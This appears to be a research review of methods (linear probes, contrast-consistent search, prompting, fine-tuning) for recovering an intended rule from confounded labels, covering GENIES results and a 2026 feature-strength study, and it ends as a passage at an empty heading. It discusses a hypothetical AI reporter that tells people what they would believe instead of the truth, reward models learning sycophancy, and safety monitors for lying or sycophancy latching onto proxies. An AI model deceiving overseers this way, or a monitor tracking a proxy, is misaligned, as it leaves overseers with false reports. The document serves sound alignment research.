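# Recovering the intended rule from confounded labels: probes, unsupervised elicitation, prompting and fine-tuning compared

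## What is the problem when training labels fit two rules?

Training labels are confounded when they fit both the rule the trainer intended and a second rule. A model trained on them may end up following either one. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* lists goal misgeneralization, shortcut learning and spurious correlations as names for this problem. It matters in AI safety because developers want classifiers for properties such as lying or harmfulness, but can often collect clear examples of only a few kinds. A large language model trained on much of the internet may already contain a concept such as truth, in which case the trainer has to locate the concept rather than teach it.

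### A worked example

A developer wants a classifier that tells computer code from ordinary prose. Every code sample she has collected uses Spanish for its comments, variable names and printed messages, and every prose sample is in English. She labels the code X and the prose Y. Her data cover only two of the four possible combinations, since they include no English code and no Spanish prose.

| | Spanish | English |
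|---|---|---|
| Code | in the training data, label X | absent |
| Prose | absent | in the training data, label Y |

"X means code" and "X means Spanish" both fit her data without a single error. More Spanish code and more English prose would not help, since both rules fit those passages too. The rules part only in the two empty cells. English code gets an X under the code rule and a Y under the language rule, and Spanish prose gets the reverse. Neither rule is wrong in itself, either: a colleague who wanted a Spanish detector could have assembled the very same dataset. Which rule the classifier follows therefore depends on the training method, and on the features that this method picks up most readily. (A small language model fine-tuned on this pair went by language.)

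The *intended criterion*, or intended rule, is the property the trainer wanted the labels to mark, here the presence of code. A *proxy* is a different property that matches the intended criterion on the training data but can differ from it elsewhere. *Confounded labels* are labels that the two explain equally or almost equally well. *Conflict cases* are test examples, such as Spanish prose, on which the two give different answers.

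Real datasets can contain proxies by accident. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, describes a classifier for harmful prompts that treated instructions about academic formatting as strong evidence of harmlessness. Such instructions correlated with harmlessness in the synthetic training data, but they have no bearing on whether a prompt is harmful.

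Models that write text also learn such accidental patterns. In the data used to train the language model Tülu 3, many answers to two-part math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the trained model repeated the phrase on new two-part problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced this behavior to the data by deleting the phrase from the training answers, after which the model never produced it.

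### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal the rule

The usual check on a classifier is to measure its accuracy on a random part of the data held out from training. In the example, every held-out passage is either Spanish code or English prose, so both rules score 100 percent. If correctly labeled conflict cases made up a share ε of the data, the language rule would score 1 − ε. With one conflict case in a hundred, it would score 99 percent and look successful, despite getting every conflict case wrong.

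D'Amour and colleagues state the point in general terms. A training procedure looks for a predictor f with low risk on the training distribution P, where the risk is the expected loss:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y its label, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure *underspecified* when it could return many predictors with nearly the same low risk. Held-out accuracy is measured on the same distribution P, so it cannot distinguish these predictors, however differently they behave on other data. In tests on image, medical and language systems, they changed only minor details such as the random seed and got models with equal held-out performance that behaved differently on other inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats it as true by definition that the training objective leaves performance outside the training distribution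 open, because it measures error only inside it.

In the skin-lesion case, the ink predicted the labels better than the lesion's appearance did, possibly because the doctors had drawn on information that the photograph did not contain. A classifier that ignored the ink would have scored lower on held-out data, so a developer who picked the most accurate model would have picked one that relied on the ink.

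D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs designed to expose a particular unwanted rule. A set of conflict cases is one such test. But someone has to think of the proxy before building the test and know the right labels for the conflict cases. Those labels may not exist if the task is to judge answers that people cannot check.

Many of the relevant experiments use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and no cutoff between "yes" and "no" is needed. When labels are confounded, an AUROC of 0.5 can come from consistently following the wrong rule as well as from guessing. For example, a classifier that tracks only language has an AUROC of 1 on passages like the training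 data, 0 on the conflict cases, and 0.5 on an even mix of all four cells.

### Four families of methods

All four families start from a pretrained language model. In most of the experiments this is a *base model*, which has been trained only to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text.

*Fine-tuning* trains the model further on labeled examples of the task, changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains two thin matrices for each one, whose product is added to it. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-8 LoRA trains only 65,536 for it.

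Developers often fine-tune a model into a *reward model*, which scores an assistant's responses, and then train the assistant toward higher scores. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, treat reward models as classifiers that predict which of two responses follows an instruction better. In their example of a confound, the rules "follow the instructions" and "imitate an agreeable human" would usually lead to the same choice of response.

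Methods that *read internal representations* take labeled examples as well, but leave the weights alone. As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers for every word or word piece. These vectors are the model's *activations*. A *linear probe* is a small classifier on top of them:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the activation vector for the text x, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets only the direction θ and the offset b, so the probe can only use what the model already computes.

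*Unsupervised elicitation* uses unlabeled examples and some fact about how correct answers must relate to one another. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS trains a probe to give confident, opposite scores to the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same question, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) present internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that the base model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other, then fine-tunes the model on them. Both methods still need human input, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues concede in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their shorter account of ICM, that people still have to describe the task.

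*Prompting* changes only the model's input text. A zero-shot prompt contains a task description and the question; a few-shot prompt adds examples with their answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) score the model's reply as the log-probability of "Yes" as the next word minus that of "No". When the labels fit two rules, the description can identify the intended one by naming it, as in "Is this passage code?" Few-shot examples from the developer's collection would bring the confound into the prompt.

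### The hypothesis that the model already has the concept

The argument for reading a model's representations is that a model has to work out the facts behind its data to predict the data well. The abstract for a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which Adrian Gerlach posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame. By the same reasoning, a model of human text should come to represent whether a statement is true, or whether a reply does what someone asked.

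Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses far less data. Clymer and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning does not teach language models new concepts, and that improving fine-tuning means eliciting representations the models already have. Yet it can shift a model's outputs toward whatever the labels reward, including mistakes and proxies. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that pretraining has already supplied the intended concept, so reading it out of the unchanged model should work better than retraining the model on flawed labels.

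The idea goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The forecast may look fine because the diamond is safe, or because a robber will tamper with the camera. To forecast the faked footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering.

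The trainers therefore attach a "reporter", a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation. They train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place, using only scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two different reporters would fit these labels. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal representation of the scene into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer that a person who saw the video would believe. Both give the same answers on the training scenes, so they have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice. If the labelers make even one mistake, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

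ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues thought direct translation could plausibly be the natural solution for a trained reporter, but they did not think anyone could rely on that.

Later papers stated the optimistic view more firmly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones. They argued that strong pretrained models "should already have good representations" of the tasks that matter for alignment, so the weak labels need only elicit them. They also noted that the strong model might instead learn to copy the weak model's errors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) described the assumption that good representations already exist as typical of this line of work. Wen and colleagues apply this assumption to mathematical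 correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, and conclude that post-training should not need to teach models much about them.

One weakness of the hypothesis is that access to the intended concept does not help much if the proxy is represented in the same place. In the vault story, the reporter has full access to the predictor's internal computation and can still turn out to be a human simulator. Spanish and code both affect a model's activations, so a probe fitted to the developer's labels can use either. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues expect the problem to get harder, since future models will probably have prominent representations of human behavior, and "what a human would say" is the proxy that the vault's owners fear.

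### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The model knows the answer" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the model represents the concept, meaning that something in its activations distinguishes code from prose, or true statements from false ones. A failed linear probe would not refute this claim, because the activations might encode the information in a form that no single direction captures.

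A stronger claim is that a method can find the concept when it has clean labels. In the example, clean labels would cover all four cells and mark code as X whatever the language. Burns, Ye and colleagues say that CCS requires activations good enough for a small probe trained on them with the true labels to be accurate. Even when this condition is met, CCS may still find a different probe. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7 percent accuracy, and CCS, which uses no labels, reached 71.2 percent.

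The hypothesis depends on the strongest claim, that a method can find the concept with confounded labels or with none. Wen and colleagues built a task that shows how this claim can fail even when the others may hold. They made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentions the sun, counted that poem as the better one, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. A language model can presumably register whether the word "sun" appears, and a few labeled pairs might well have been enough to single out that feature. But ICM did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the poems or the instruction connected quality with the sun.

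High accuracy from a probe trained on clean labels is therefore weak evidence about how the same probe would handle the developer's Spanish code and English prose. Canavan and colleagues design their experiments around this problem. The methods they test get unlabeled examples of a hard task, labeled examples of an easier one, or both. Separate "ceiling" versions get the true labels for the hard task, and the difference in performance shows how much is lost without those labels.

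## Do methods that read internal representations generalize better than fine-tuning on the same labels?

In a 2023 comparison on LLaMA models, the best method for reading representations generalized slightly better on average than fine-tuning on the same labels, but more than half of its lead came from a single test. Clymer and colleagues made the comparison with GENIES, their benchmark for reward models. Because nobody can directly measure whether a reward model judges superhuman work correctly, the benchmark uses shifts that people can check, such as from simple math problems to hard ones, as rough analogies.

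### How the benchmark works

Each test is a *distribution shift*, which pairs a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. In each example, the reward model chooses between two responses to an instruction. For an instruction to name Saturn's largest moon, the responses might be Titan (the good response) and Europa. A method may use labels only from the source dataset, and it receives the target examples one at a time, so it cannot search them for clusters.

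The reward models start from LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Clymer and colleagues replaced the final layer, which predicts the next word piece, with a randomly initialized layer that outputs a single score r. The probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). Most of their results are for LLaMA-30B, which has roughly 30 billion weights.

They built 69 shifts. In the "extreme" shifts, the target differs a great deal from the source, but nobody designed it to expose a particular proxy. Examples are the shifts from Python programming to US history and from English to Spanish. The "probing" shifts each test for one suspected mistake, so they come closer to the conflict cases of the code and Spanish example. Three of them show the idea:

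- In the length shift, the better response in the source is always the shorter one, and in the target it is always the longer one. "Pick the shorter response" fits every training label and fails on every test example.
- In the reward shift, the source contains ordinary instructions and exam questions. The target instructions forbid something and mention a reward for doing it anyway. One asks for an animal that barks, rules out capital letters, and adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100.
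- In the wrong-answer shift, the source is the same, but the target instructions ask for an incorrect answer. A model that learned "pick the accurate response" will get these wrong.

Clymer and colleagues then chose 15 varied shifts for the benchmark, favoring those on which standard fine-tuning generalized poorly. This makes the benchmark hard, but it also biases the comparison against fine-tuning, because they did not select for shifts on which the other methods did poorly.

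The labels are mostly correct. ChatGPT wrote at least part of most of the datasets, but a student who checked samples from seven of them agreed with about 94 percent of the labels on average. The exception was a dataset that asks which of two Reddit comments got more upvotes, where the student agreed with only 14 of 23 labels. This dataset is the target of one of the 15 shifts.

### Elicitation and differential elicitation

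A low score on a target can mean that the method found the wrong rule or that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. To separate the two, Clymer and colleagues use three accuracies, all measured on the target task:

- S is the accuracy after training on the source.
- T is the accuracy after training on up to 650 examples of the target task itself, with whichever method works best. Where the target contains giveaway cues, they measure T on a version without them.
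- Z is the accuracy of a "zero-shot" policy that involves no training.

The zero-shot policy picks the response with the higher average log-probability per token (word piece):

L(r) = (1/|r|) · Σ log P(t)

The sum runs over the |r| tokens t of the response r. The response with the higher L is the one with the lower *perplexity*, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The model is never asked which response follows the instruction, so Z does not measure what it could do if told the intended criterion.

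*Elicitation* is S/T, the share of the model's demonstrated ability that it shows after training on the source. *Differential elicitation* is (S − Z)/T, which subtracts the zero-shot policy's performance from S before dividing.

For a model fine-tuned on programming and tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, S was 0.588, Z was 0.407 and T was 0.939. Elicitation was therefore 0.588/0.939, or 63 percent, and differential elicitation was (0.588 − 0.407)/0.939, or 19 percent. Random guessing would have given a differential elicitation of (0.5 − 0.407)/0.939, or 10 percent. When the lower-perplexity answer is usually wrong, a method can get a positive differential elicitation without learning anything.

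In the search for T, LoRA fine-tuning was the best method for 81 percent of the target datasets, and mass mean shift, the strongest representation method, was the best for 13 percent. Fine-tuning therefore usually works better than reading representations when the training labels come from the target task. Any advantage of reading representations has to come from cases where the labels are misleading.

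### What the fine-tuned models learned

Fine-tuning appeared to generalize well on the extreme shifts. LLaMA-30B reached 87 percent elicitation on US history after LoRA fine-tuning on Python problems. It reached 96 percent on problems in an altered version of Python after training on the normal language. Results like these suggest that the model had learned a general concept of following instructions.

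The results on the probing shifts contradict that reading. *New paper shows truthfulness and instruction following don't*, a post about the study by one of the researchers, reports that elicitation averaged 85 percent on the extreme shifts and 53 percent, about the level of guessing, on the probing ones. Models trained on the sources of the extreme shifts also failed the probing tests. For example, after training on pattern puzzles, LLaMA-30B correctly answered only 13 percent of a set of questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have an intuitive but wrong answer.

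Averaged over all targets, the fine-tuned model was 66 percent accurate. It agreed more often, on 70 percent of examples, with the zero-shot policy, which picks the response with the lower perplexity.

This is odd, because nothing in the setup favors likely text. The scoring layer starts out random, and swapping the "good" and "bad" labels would have produced a model that makes the opposite choices. Clymer and colleagues tested several explanations.

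One possible explanation is that both policies fail on the same examples because those examples are hard. But T was close to 1 for most targets and had almost no correlation with accuracy after training on the source (r below 0.07), while zero-shot accuracy correlated with accuracy after training at 0.7.

Another explanation is that the model learned to use low perplexity as a proxy for the better response from the source data. There, the better response had the lower perplexity 78 percent of the time for the extreme shifts and 67 percent of the time for the probing ones. If so, sources with a stronger pattern should have led to more mistakes in common with the zero-shot policy, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues also trained on datasets in which the better response usually had the *higher* perplexity. A model that relied on perplexity should have learned to prefer unlikely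 text, and its target accuracy should have fallen where zero-shot accuracy rose. Instead, the relationship between the two accuracies disappeared but did not reverse. This test is not decisive, because many of these datasets were narrow and offered easier cues, such as words that appear in all the preferred responses.

They also suggest that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, are more salient to the model and happen to go with low perplexity, though they call the evidence for this weak. Perplexity predicts much of what the fine-tuned model does, but the experiments do not show that the model uses it.

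As model size increased from 3 to 30 billion parameters, accuracy rose on the extreme shifts but not on the probing ones, and the fine-tuned models' mistakes overlapped more with those of the zero-shot policy. This trend covers only a tenfold range, and all of these models are small by 2026 standards.

### Three ways to find a direction

The representation methods in GENIES all look for a direction in the activations that separates good responses from bad ones.

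*Mass mean shift* comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which used it to steer a model rather than to classify text. For a given attention head, a part of a layer that carries information from one position in the text to another, they subtracted the average activation over false answers from the average over true answers. They then added a multiple of the difference to the head's output while the model wrote. They were motivated by a gap of about 40 points between how accurately a probe could classify answers to TruthfulQA and how often LLaMA-7B answered truthfully. The probe had truth labels from the same dataset, so the gap is evidence only about clean labels.

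Clymer and colleagues turned the technique into a classifier:

1. Run each source response, together with its instruction, through the model and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a small logistic classifier on each head with the source labels, and keep the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average activation for bad responses from the average for good ones: v_h = mean(good) − mean(bad).
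4. For a new pair of responses, compute s = (1/48) · Σ cos(a_h(y₁) − a_h(y₂), v_h), where a_h is the output of head h. Pick y₁ if s is positive and y₂ otherwise.

A logistic probe fits the direction that best separates the training labels. Mass mean shift uses only the difference between the average activations of the two classes, so it is less able to fit small regularities in the training set. It still can't distinguish the intended criterion from a proxy that always accompanies it.

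The earlier code example shows why. Suppose that code moves the activations by a vector c from some midpoint and prose moves them by −c, that Spanish moves them by s and English by −s, and that the effects add up. Spanish code then lies at c + s and English prose at −c − s, so the difference of means is 2(c + s). English code lies at c − s. Its score along the direction is

2(c + s)·(c − s) = 2(|c|² − |s|²)

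The result is positive if code moves the activations further than Spanish does, and negative if it moves them less. The classifier therefore tracks the feature with the larger effect, whichever one the developer meant. Real activations are more complicated, and the cosine in step 4 rescales the scores, but averaging alone does not remove a proxy.

*Linear artificial tomography* (LAT) tries to pick out a concept by naming it in the prompt. *Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced it with a template like "Consider the amount of [concept] in the following", followed by the text to examine. The experimenter records the activations for many texts, usually at the last token, and fits a linear model to them. According to a survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), the original version takes the differences between activations on contrasting texts and uses principal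 component analysis to find the direction along which they vary most.

For the version of LAT in GENIES, Clymer and colleagues took the difference of means instead, and they used the full activation vectors of the 16 best layers rather than single attention heads. They tried it with two prompts. Prompt 1 was the same plain text used for mass mean shift, so the two methods differed only in which activations they used. In Prompt 2, they told the model to consider how far the responder follows the instruction, and they took the activations from the words "followed the instruction".

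*Contrastive representation arithmetic* (CRA) is their own hybrid. After each response they add a question, whether the responder successfully followed the instruction, and then the answer "Yes" or "No". With P for the preferred response of a pair, D for the dispreferred one, and φ for the activations, the direction is

v = (1/n) · Σ { [φ(Pᵢ, Yes) − φ(Pᵢ, No)] − [φ(Dᵢ, Yes) − φ(Dᵢ, No)] }

Features of the response itself, such as its length, occur in both terms of a bracket and should cancel. The difference between the words "Yes" and "No" occurs in both brackets and should also cancel. The difference between a true answer and a false one should remain, because "Yes" is true after P and false after D. CCS uses the same Yes and No versions, but no labels.

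### The average scores

The table gives the results for LLaMA-30B. A method that matched T on all 15 shifts would have a differential elicitation of 48 percent. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy when training and test examples come from the same dataset, averaged over the benchmark's targets.

| Method | Differential elicitation, 15 shifts | In-distribution accuracy | Calibration error | Extreme shifts | Probing shifts |
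|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 12% | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| LAT, prompt 1 | 9% | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| CRA | 9% | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| LAT, prompt 2 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| CCS | 4% | 0.53 | not given | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 4% | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Few-shot | 1% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Zero-shot | 0% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
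| Random | −1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| Prompt tuning | −1% | 0.84 | 0.34 | −0.06 | 0.09 |

Mass mean shift generalizes eight points better than LoRA, although it is eight points less accurate in distribution. A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that generalized worse here. Still, mass mean shift gets only a quarter of the way to the ceiling.

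The lead shrinks outside the 15 selected shifts. The two methods tie at 0.07 across all extreme shifts, and mass mean shift leads by 0.14 to 0.09 across all probing shifts. The post about the study likewise reports that methods for reading a model's internals "don't generalize much better".

Keeping the model's weights fixed does not alone explain the lead. Prompt tuning also keeps them fixed, training only a few extra input vectors, and it scored −1 percent, although some earlier work had suggested that this approach would help generalization. Naming the criterion did not help LAT, whose score fell from 9 percent with the plain prompt to 4 percent with the prompt about following the instruction.

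CCS has the highest score on the probing shifts, 0.16, but random choices score 0.08 there because the zero-shot policy often does worse than chance on these targets. On the extreme shifts, CCS scores −0.20 and random choices score −0.24. CCS had barely learned to tell good responses from bad ones, with an in-distribution accuracy of 0.53, so its score on the probing shifts is not evidence that it found the intended criterion.

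The few-shot row is also weak evidence about prompting. It uses the zero-shot policy with five source examples before the target example, and these hardly changed its choices. The prompt does not include the criterion, though a base model from 2023 might have made little use of it.

*Calibration error* measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. Clymer and colleagues divide the predictions into five bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. If a classifier is 90 percent confident on average in a bin but right only 60 percent of the time, its error for that bin is 0.3. The representation methods do better than LoRA on this measure, with errors of about 0.3 against 0.37. However, they don't produce probabilities, so Clymer and colleagues fitted an extra logistic function on source data to convert their scores.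 LoRA's probabilities come straight from the reward model, and a similar correction might have improved them. Random guessing has the lowest error, 0.01, because its confidence and accuracy are both about 50 percent.

### The results shift by shift

The study's appendix scores each of the 15 shifts separately, which shows differences that the averages hide. LoRA scores higher than mass mean shift on eight shifts and lower on seven. Many of the differences are tiny, but mass mean shift scores higher on five of the seven shifts where the difference exceeds 0.05.

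| Shift | LoRA | Mass mean shift | LAT, prompt 1 | CRA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers better → long answers better | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary instructions → sycophancy test | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.41 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary instructions → requests for wrong answers | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary instructions → offers of a reward | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
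| Ordinary instructions → TruthfulQA | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Low-quality responses → high-quality responses | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The length shift dominates the comparison. The score of 0.52 for random choices implies that the zero-shot policy and LoRA, which matched it, were both wrong on nearly every target example. The fine-tuned model had learned to pick the shorter response. Mass mean shift avoided this failure, but its accuracy of about 60 percent was too close to chance to show clearly that it had found the intended criterion. Length should not have affected CRA if the cancellation in its formula worked as planned, but CRA scored slightly below random.

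Averaging the appendix figures gives 14.5 percent for mass mean shift and 8 percent for LoRA, which does not quite match the published 12 and 4 percent. Without the length shift, the averages are 11.1 and 8.6 percent. A 2.5-point gap over 14 shifts chosen because LoRA did poorly on them is weak evidence that mass mean shift generalizes better overall.

The sycophancy test, which checks whether a model panders to the user, is better evidence for the representation methods. Converted to accuracy, the scores are about 42 percent for LoRA, 74 percent for mass mean shift, and 91 percent for LAT. The labels were identical, so the intended answer was available in the activations and fine-tuning failed to recover it. But CRA, which also works from activations, got only about 29 percent.

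Every labeled method failed when the request was for a wrong answer. LoRA was right about 10 percent of the time and mass mean shift about 11 percent. Both had evidently learned something like "pick the accurate response", and reading the activations reproduced this proxy as faithfully as fine-tuning did. On the reward shift, no method did better than guessing. When both learned from ordinary instructions, LoRA beat mass mean shift by ten points on TruthfulQA, the dataset for which Li and colleagues originally developed that method.

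Clymer and colleagues report that mass mean shift was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts. The appendix results match that count if "close" means within 0.05 of random choices. The six are the last four in the table, the shift from math to Reddit upvotes, and a test of whether models favor their own survival and influence. By the same standard, LoRA was close to chance or worse on five. No method was consistently best. The methods' differential elicitation scores also correlated strongly across shifts, which Clymer and colleagues take as a sign that the methods were drawing on similar representations.

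### What a few conflict cases change

Clymer and colleagues also mixed target examples into the source data before fine-tuning with LoRA. On the shift from ordinary instructions to the sycophancy test, accuracy rose sharply when 6 of the 650 training examples came from the target, so six labels changed the rule that the fine-tuned model learned.

The length shift was much harder to correct. The model kept choosing by length even when 10 percent of its training examples contradicted the length rule. Its training loss still fell to almost zero, so it had fitted the exceptions too. Clymer and colleagues suspect that it memorized them instead of dropping the rule.

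This experiment used only LoRA. By the earlier algebra, mass mean shift would probably respond differently. If a share ε of the training examples are conflict cases, the difference of means becomes 2(c + (1 − 2ε)s), so six conflict cases in 650 examples would weaken the proxy's contribution by about 2 percent. An average gives each example the same small weight, however informative it is, whereas fine-tuning keeps adjusting the model until it gets the exceptions right. A developer who can label a few conflict cases may therefore gain more from fine-tuning on them than from switching to mass mean shift.

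### Later tests of the same ideas

A code repository called *repr preference optimization* also uses the GENIES shifts to compare direct preference optimization, a way of fine-tuning on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, with methods that train a model's hidden states. The project, a self-described work in progress, tests new training methods and does not repeat the comparison between LoRA and mass mean shift.

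Other work supports the narrower claim that a difference of means transfers better than more elaborate linear probes. *The Geometry of Truth* claims this for datasets of true and false factual statements. In the comments on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a 2024 LessWrong post, one researcher reports that correcting the difference of means for the spread of the activations, as linear discriminant analysis does, helped on data like the training set but hurt on other data.

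The same discussion addresses the perplexity problem using negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", which language models tend to assign higher probability when they are false. In two such datasets, the correlations between truth and LLaMA-2-70B's log-probability were −0.63 and −0.89. Truth probes often still worked on these datasets, so a direction in the activations can follow truth where it conflicts with likelihood, at least for short factual statements, which are easier to judge than which response obeys an instruction.

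In a recent medical study, difference-of-means probes outperformed logistic probes only when the test text differed greatly from the training text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained both on textbook-style text and tested them on the same held-out facts in other styles. They performed about equally in most styles, but on clinical notes, which use terse shorthand, the difference of means had a higher AUROC in all four models, by 0.07 on average. The paper suggests that the logistic probe fits the textbook style too closely. Like the studies of truth probes, this one compares probes only with one another, so it cannot show that either would beat fine-tuning.

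The clearest recent example of a classifier on frozen features outperforming LoRA comes from image recognition. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) trained detectors for AI-generated images on fakes from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so "made by AI" and "made by this generator" fit the labels equally well. On a separate collection of images, a linear classifier on the frozen features of a vision model called PE was 95.9 percent accurate. After LoRA fine-tuning at rank 8, accuracy fell to 63.5 percent. The proposed explanation is that LoRA adapted the model to the quirks of the one generator and overwrote broader knowledge from pretraining. The hypothesis predicts this result, and the gap is far larger than the average gap in GENIES. But a language model need not have a feature for "follows the instruction" just because a vision model has one that separates real from generated images.

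## Which feature does a probe follow, and which does a fine-tuned model follow?

A linear probe mostly follows whichever feature changes the model's average activations more. Fine-tuned models favor features in a related but different order, and it is easier to influence which feature they follow. The main evidence is a 2026 study in which researchers trained both kinds of classifier on hundreds of datasets like the one with Spanish code and English prose. The GENIES comparison showed that both methods can learn a proxy, but its 15 shifts were too few and too varied to show why a classifier learns one feature rather than another.

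### How the contests work

The researchers chose 37 binary features. Some concern form or style, such as whether a passage contains code, addresses the reader as "you", or includes many exact figures. Others concern content, such as whether it asserts something false, gives harmful advice, or agrees with a user's mistaken claim. Nine are marks that a program adds, including the word "walnut", a random string, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits.

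Any two features form a grid of four cells, like the table for code and Spanish. The 37 features give 666 pairs, and the researchers could fill all four cells for 663 of them. For each of these 663 pairs, they trained classifiers on two opposite cells and tested them on the other two. They then swapped the training and test cells and repeated the contest, for a total of 1,326 contests. For code and Spanish, the swap made English code and Spanish prose the training data.

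Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that every passage had the intended value of both features. Both classes covered the same topics, so a passage's topic did not predict its label. The researchers matched passage lengths in the test cells but not in the training cells.

Most of the experiments use Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba with about 1.7 billion weights. The researchers compared three classifiers:

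- The *full fine-tune* gets a prompt with the passage, a statement that it belongs to category X or Y, and a request for a single letter. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make the correct letter more likely.
- The *passage-averaged probe* is a linear probe on the activations averaged over all the tokens in the passage. It gets the passage without the question.
- The *answer-token probe* uses the activations at the last token of the full prompt, where the model is about to give its answer.

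### A rating for each feature

To measure which feature a classifier follows, the researchers used log-odds. If the classifier gives an answer probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), in units called nats. For features A and B, the *feature difference* is

D(A, B) = ½(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the average log-odds toward the answer that feature A implies, one for each of the two conflict cells. The classifier follows A if D is positive and B if D is negative.

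In one contest between emotional tone and lying, the classifier labeled an accurate but gushing passage about the human skeleton "emotional" by 10.4 nats. It labeled a flat passage claiming that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides "not emotional" by 5.6 nats. If both passages were typical of their cells, D would be (10.4 + 5.6)/2 = 8 nats, or odds of roughly 3,000 to 1 in favor of tone over truth.

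*Feature strength* is a number s for each feature, chosen so that

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

The feature strengths work like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. The researchers fitted the strengths by least squares, separately for each method, so a feature can be strong for a probe and weak for fine-tuning. Only the gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction.

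A single strength per feature might not have been enough to predict the results, for example if Spanish beat code, code beat formality, and formality beat Spanish. To check, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs, and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| R² for predicted feature differences | 0.74 | 0.85 |
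| Correctly predicted winners | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Triplets with a consistent order | 98.4% | 99.7% |

R² is the share of the variation in D that the predictions account for. The last row shows how often A also beats C when A beats B and B beats C. With such a consistent order, a developer could estimate which of two features will win without training on that pair.

Accidental differences between the passages do not seem to explain the results. Length predicted the winner with an accuracy of 0.53, and topic and paragraph layout were at chance (0.50). A predictor based only on word counts reached 0.67, which the researchers attribute to features such as language and code that naturally involve different vocabularies.

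Leetspeak and language, which affect a whole passage, are among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI are among the weakest, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build a safety monitor from confounded labels. If a developer's only examples of sycophancy come from conversations in which the user is seeking validation, her monitor may learn to detect validation-seeking users instead and miss sycophancy toward everyone else.

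### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

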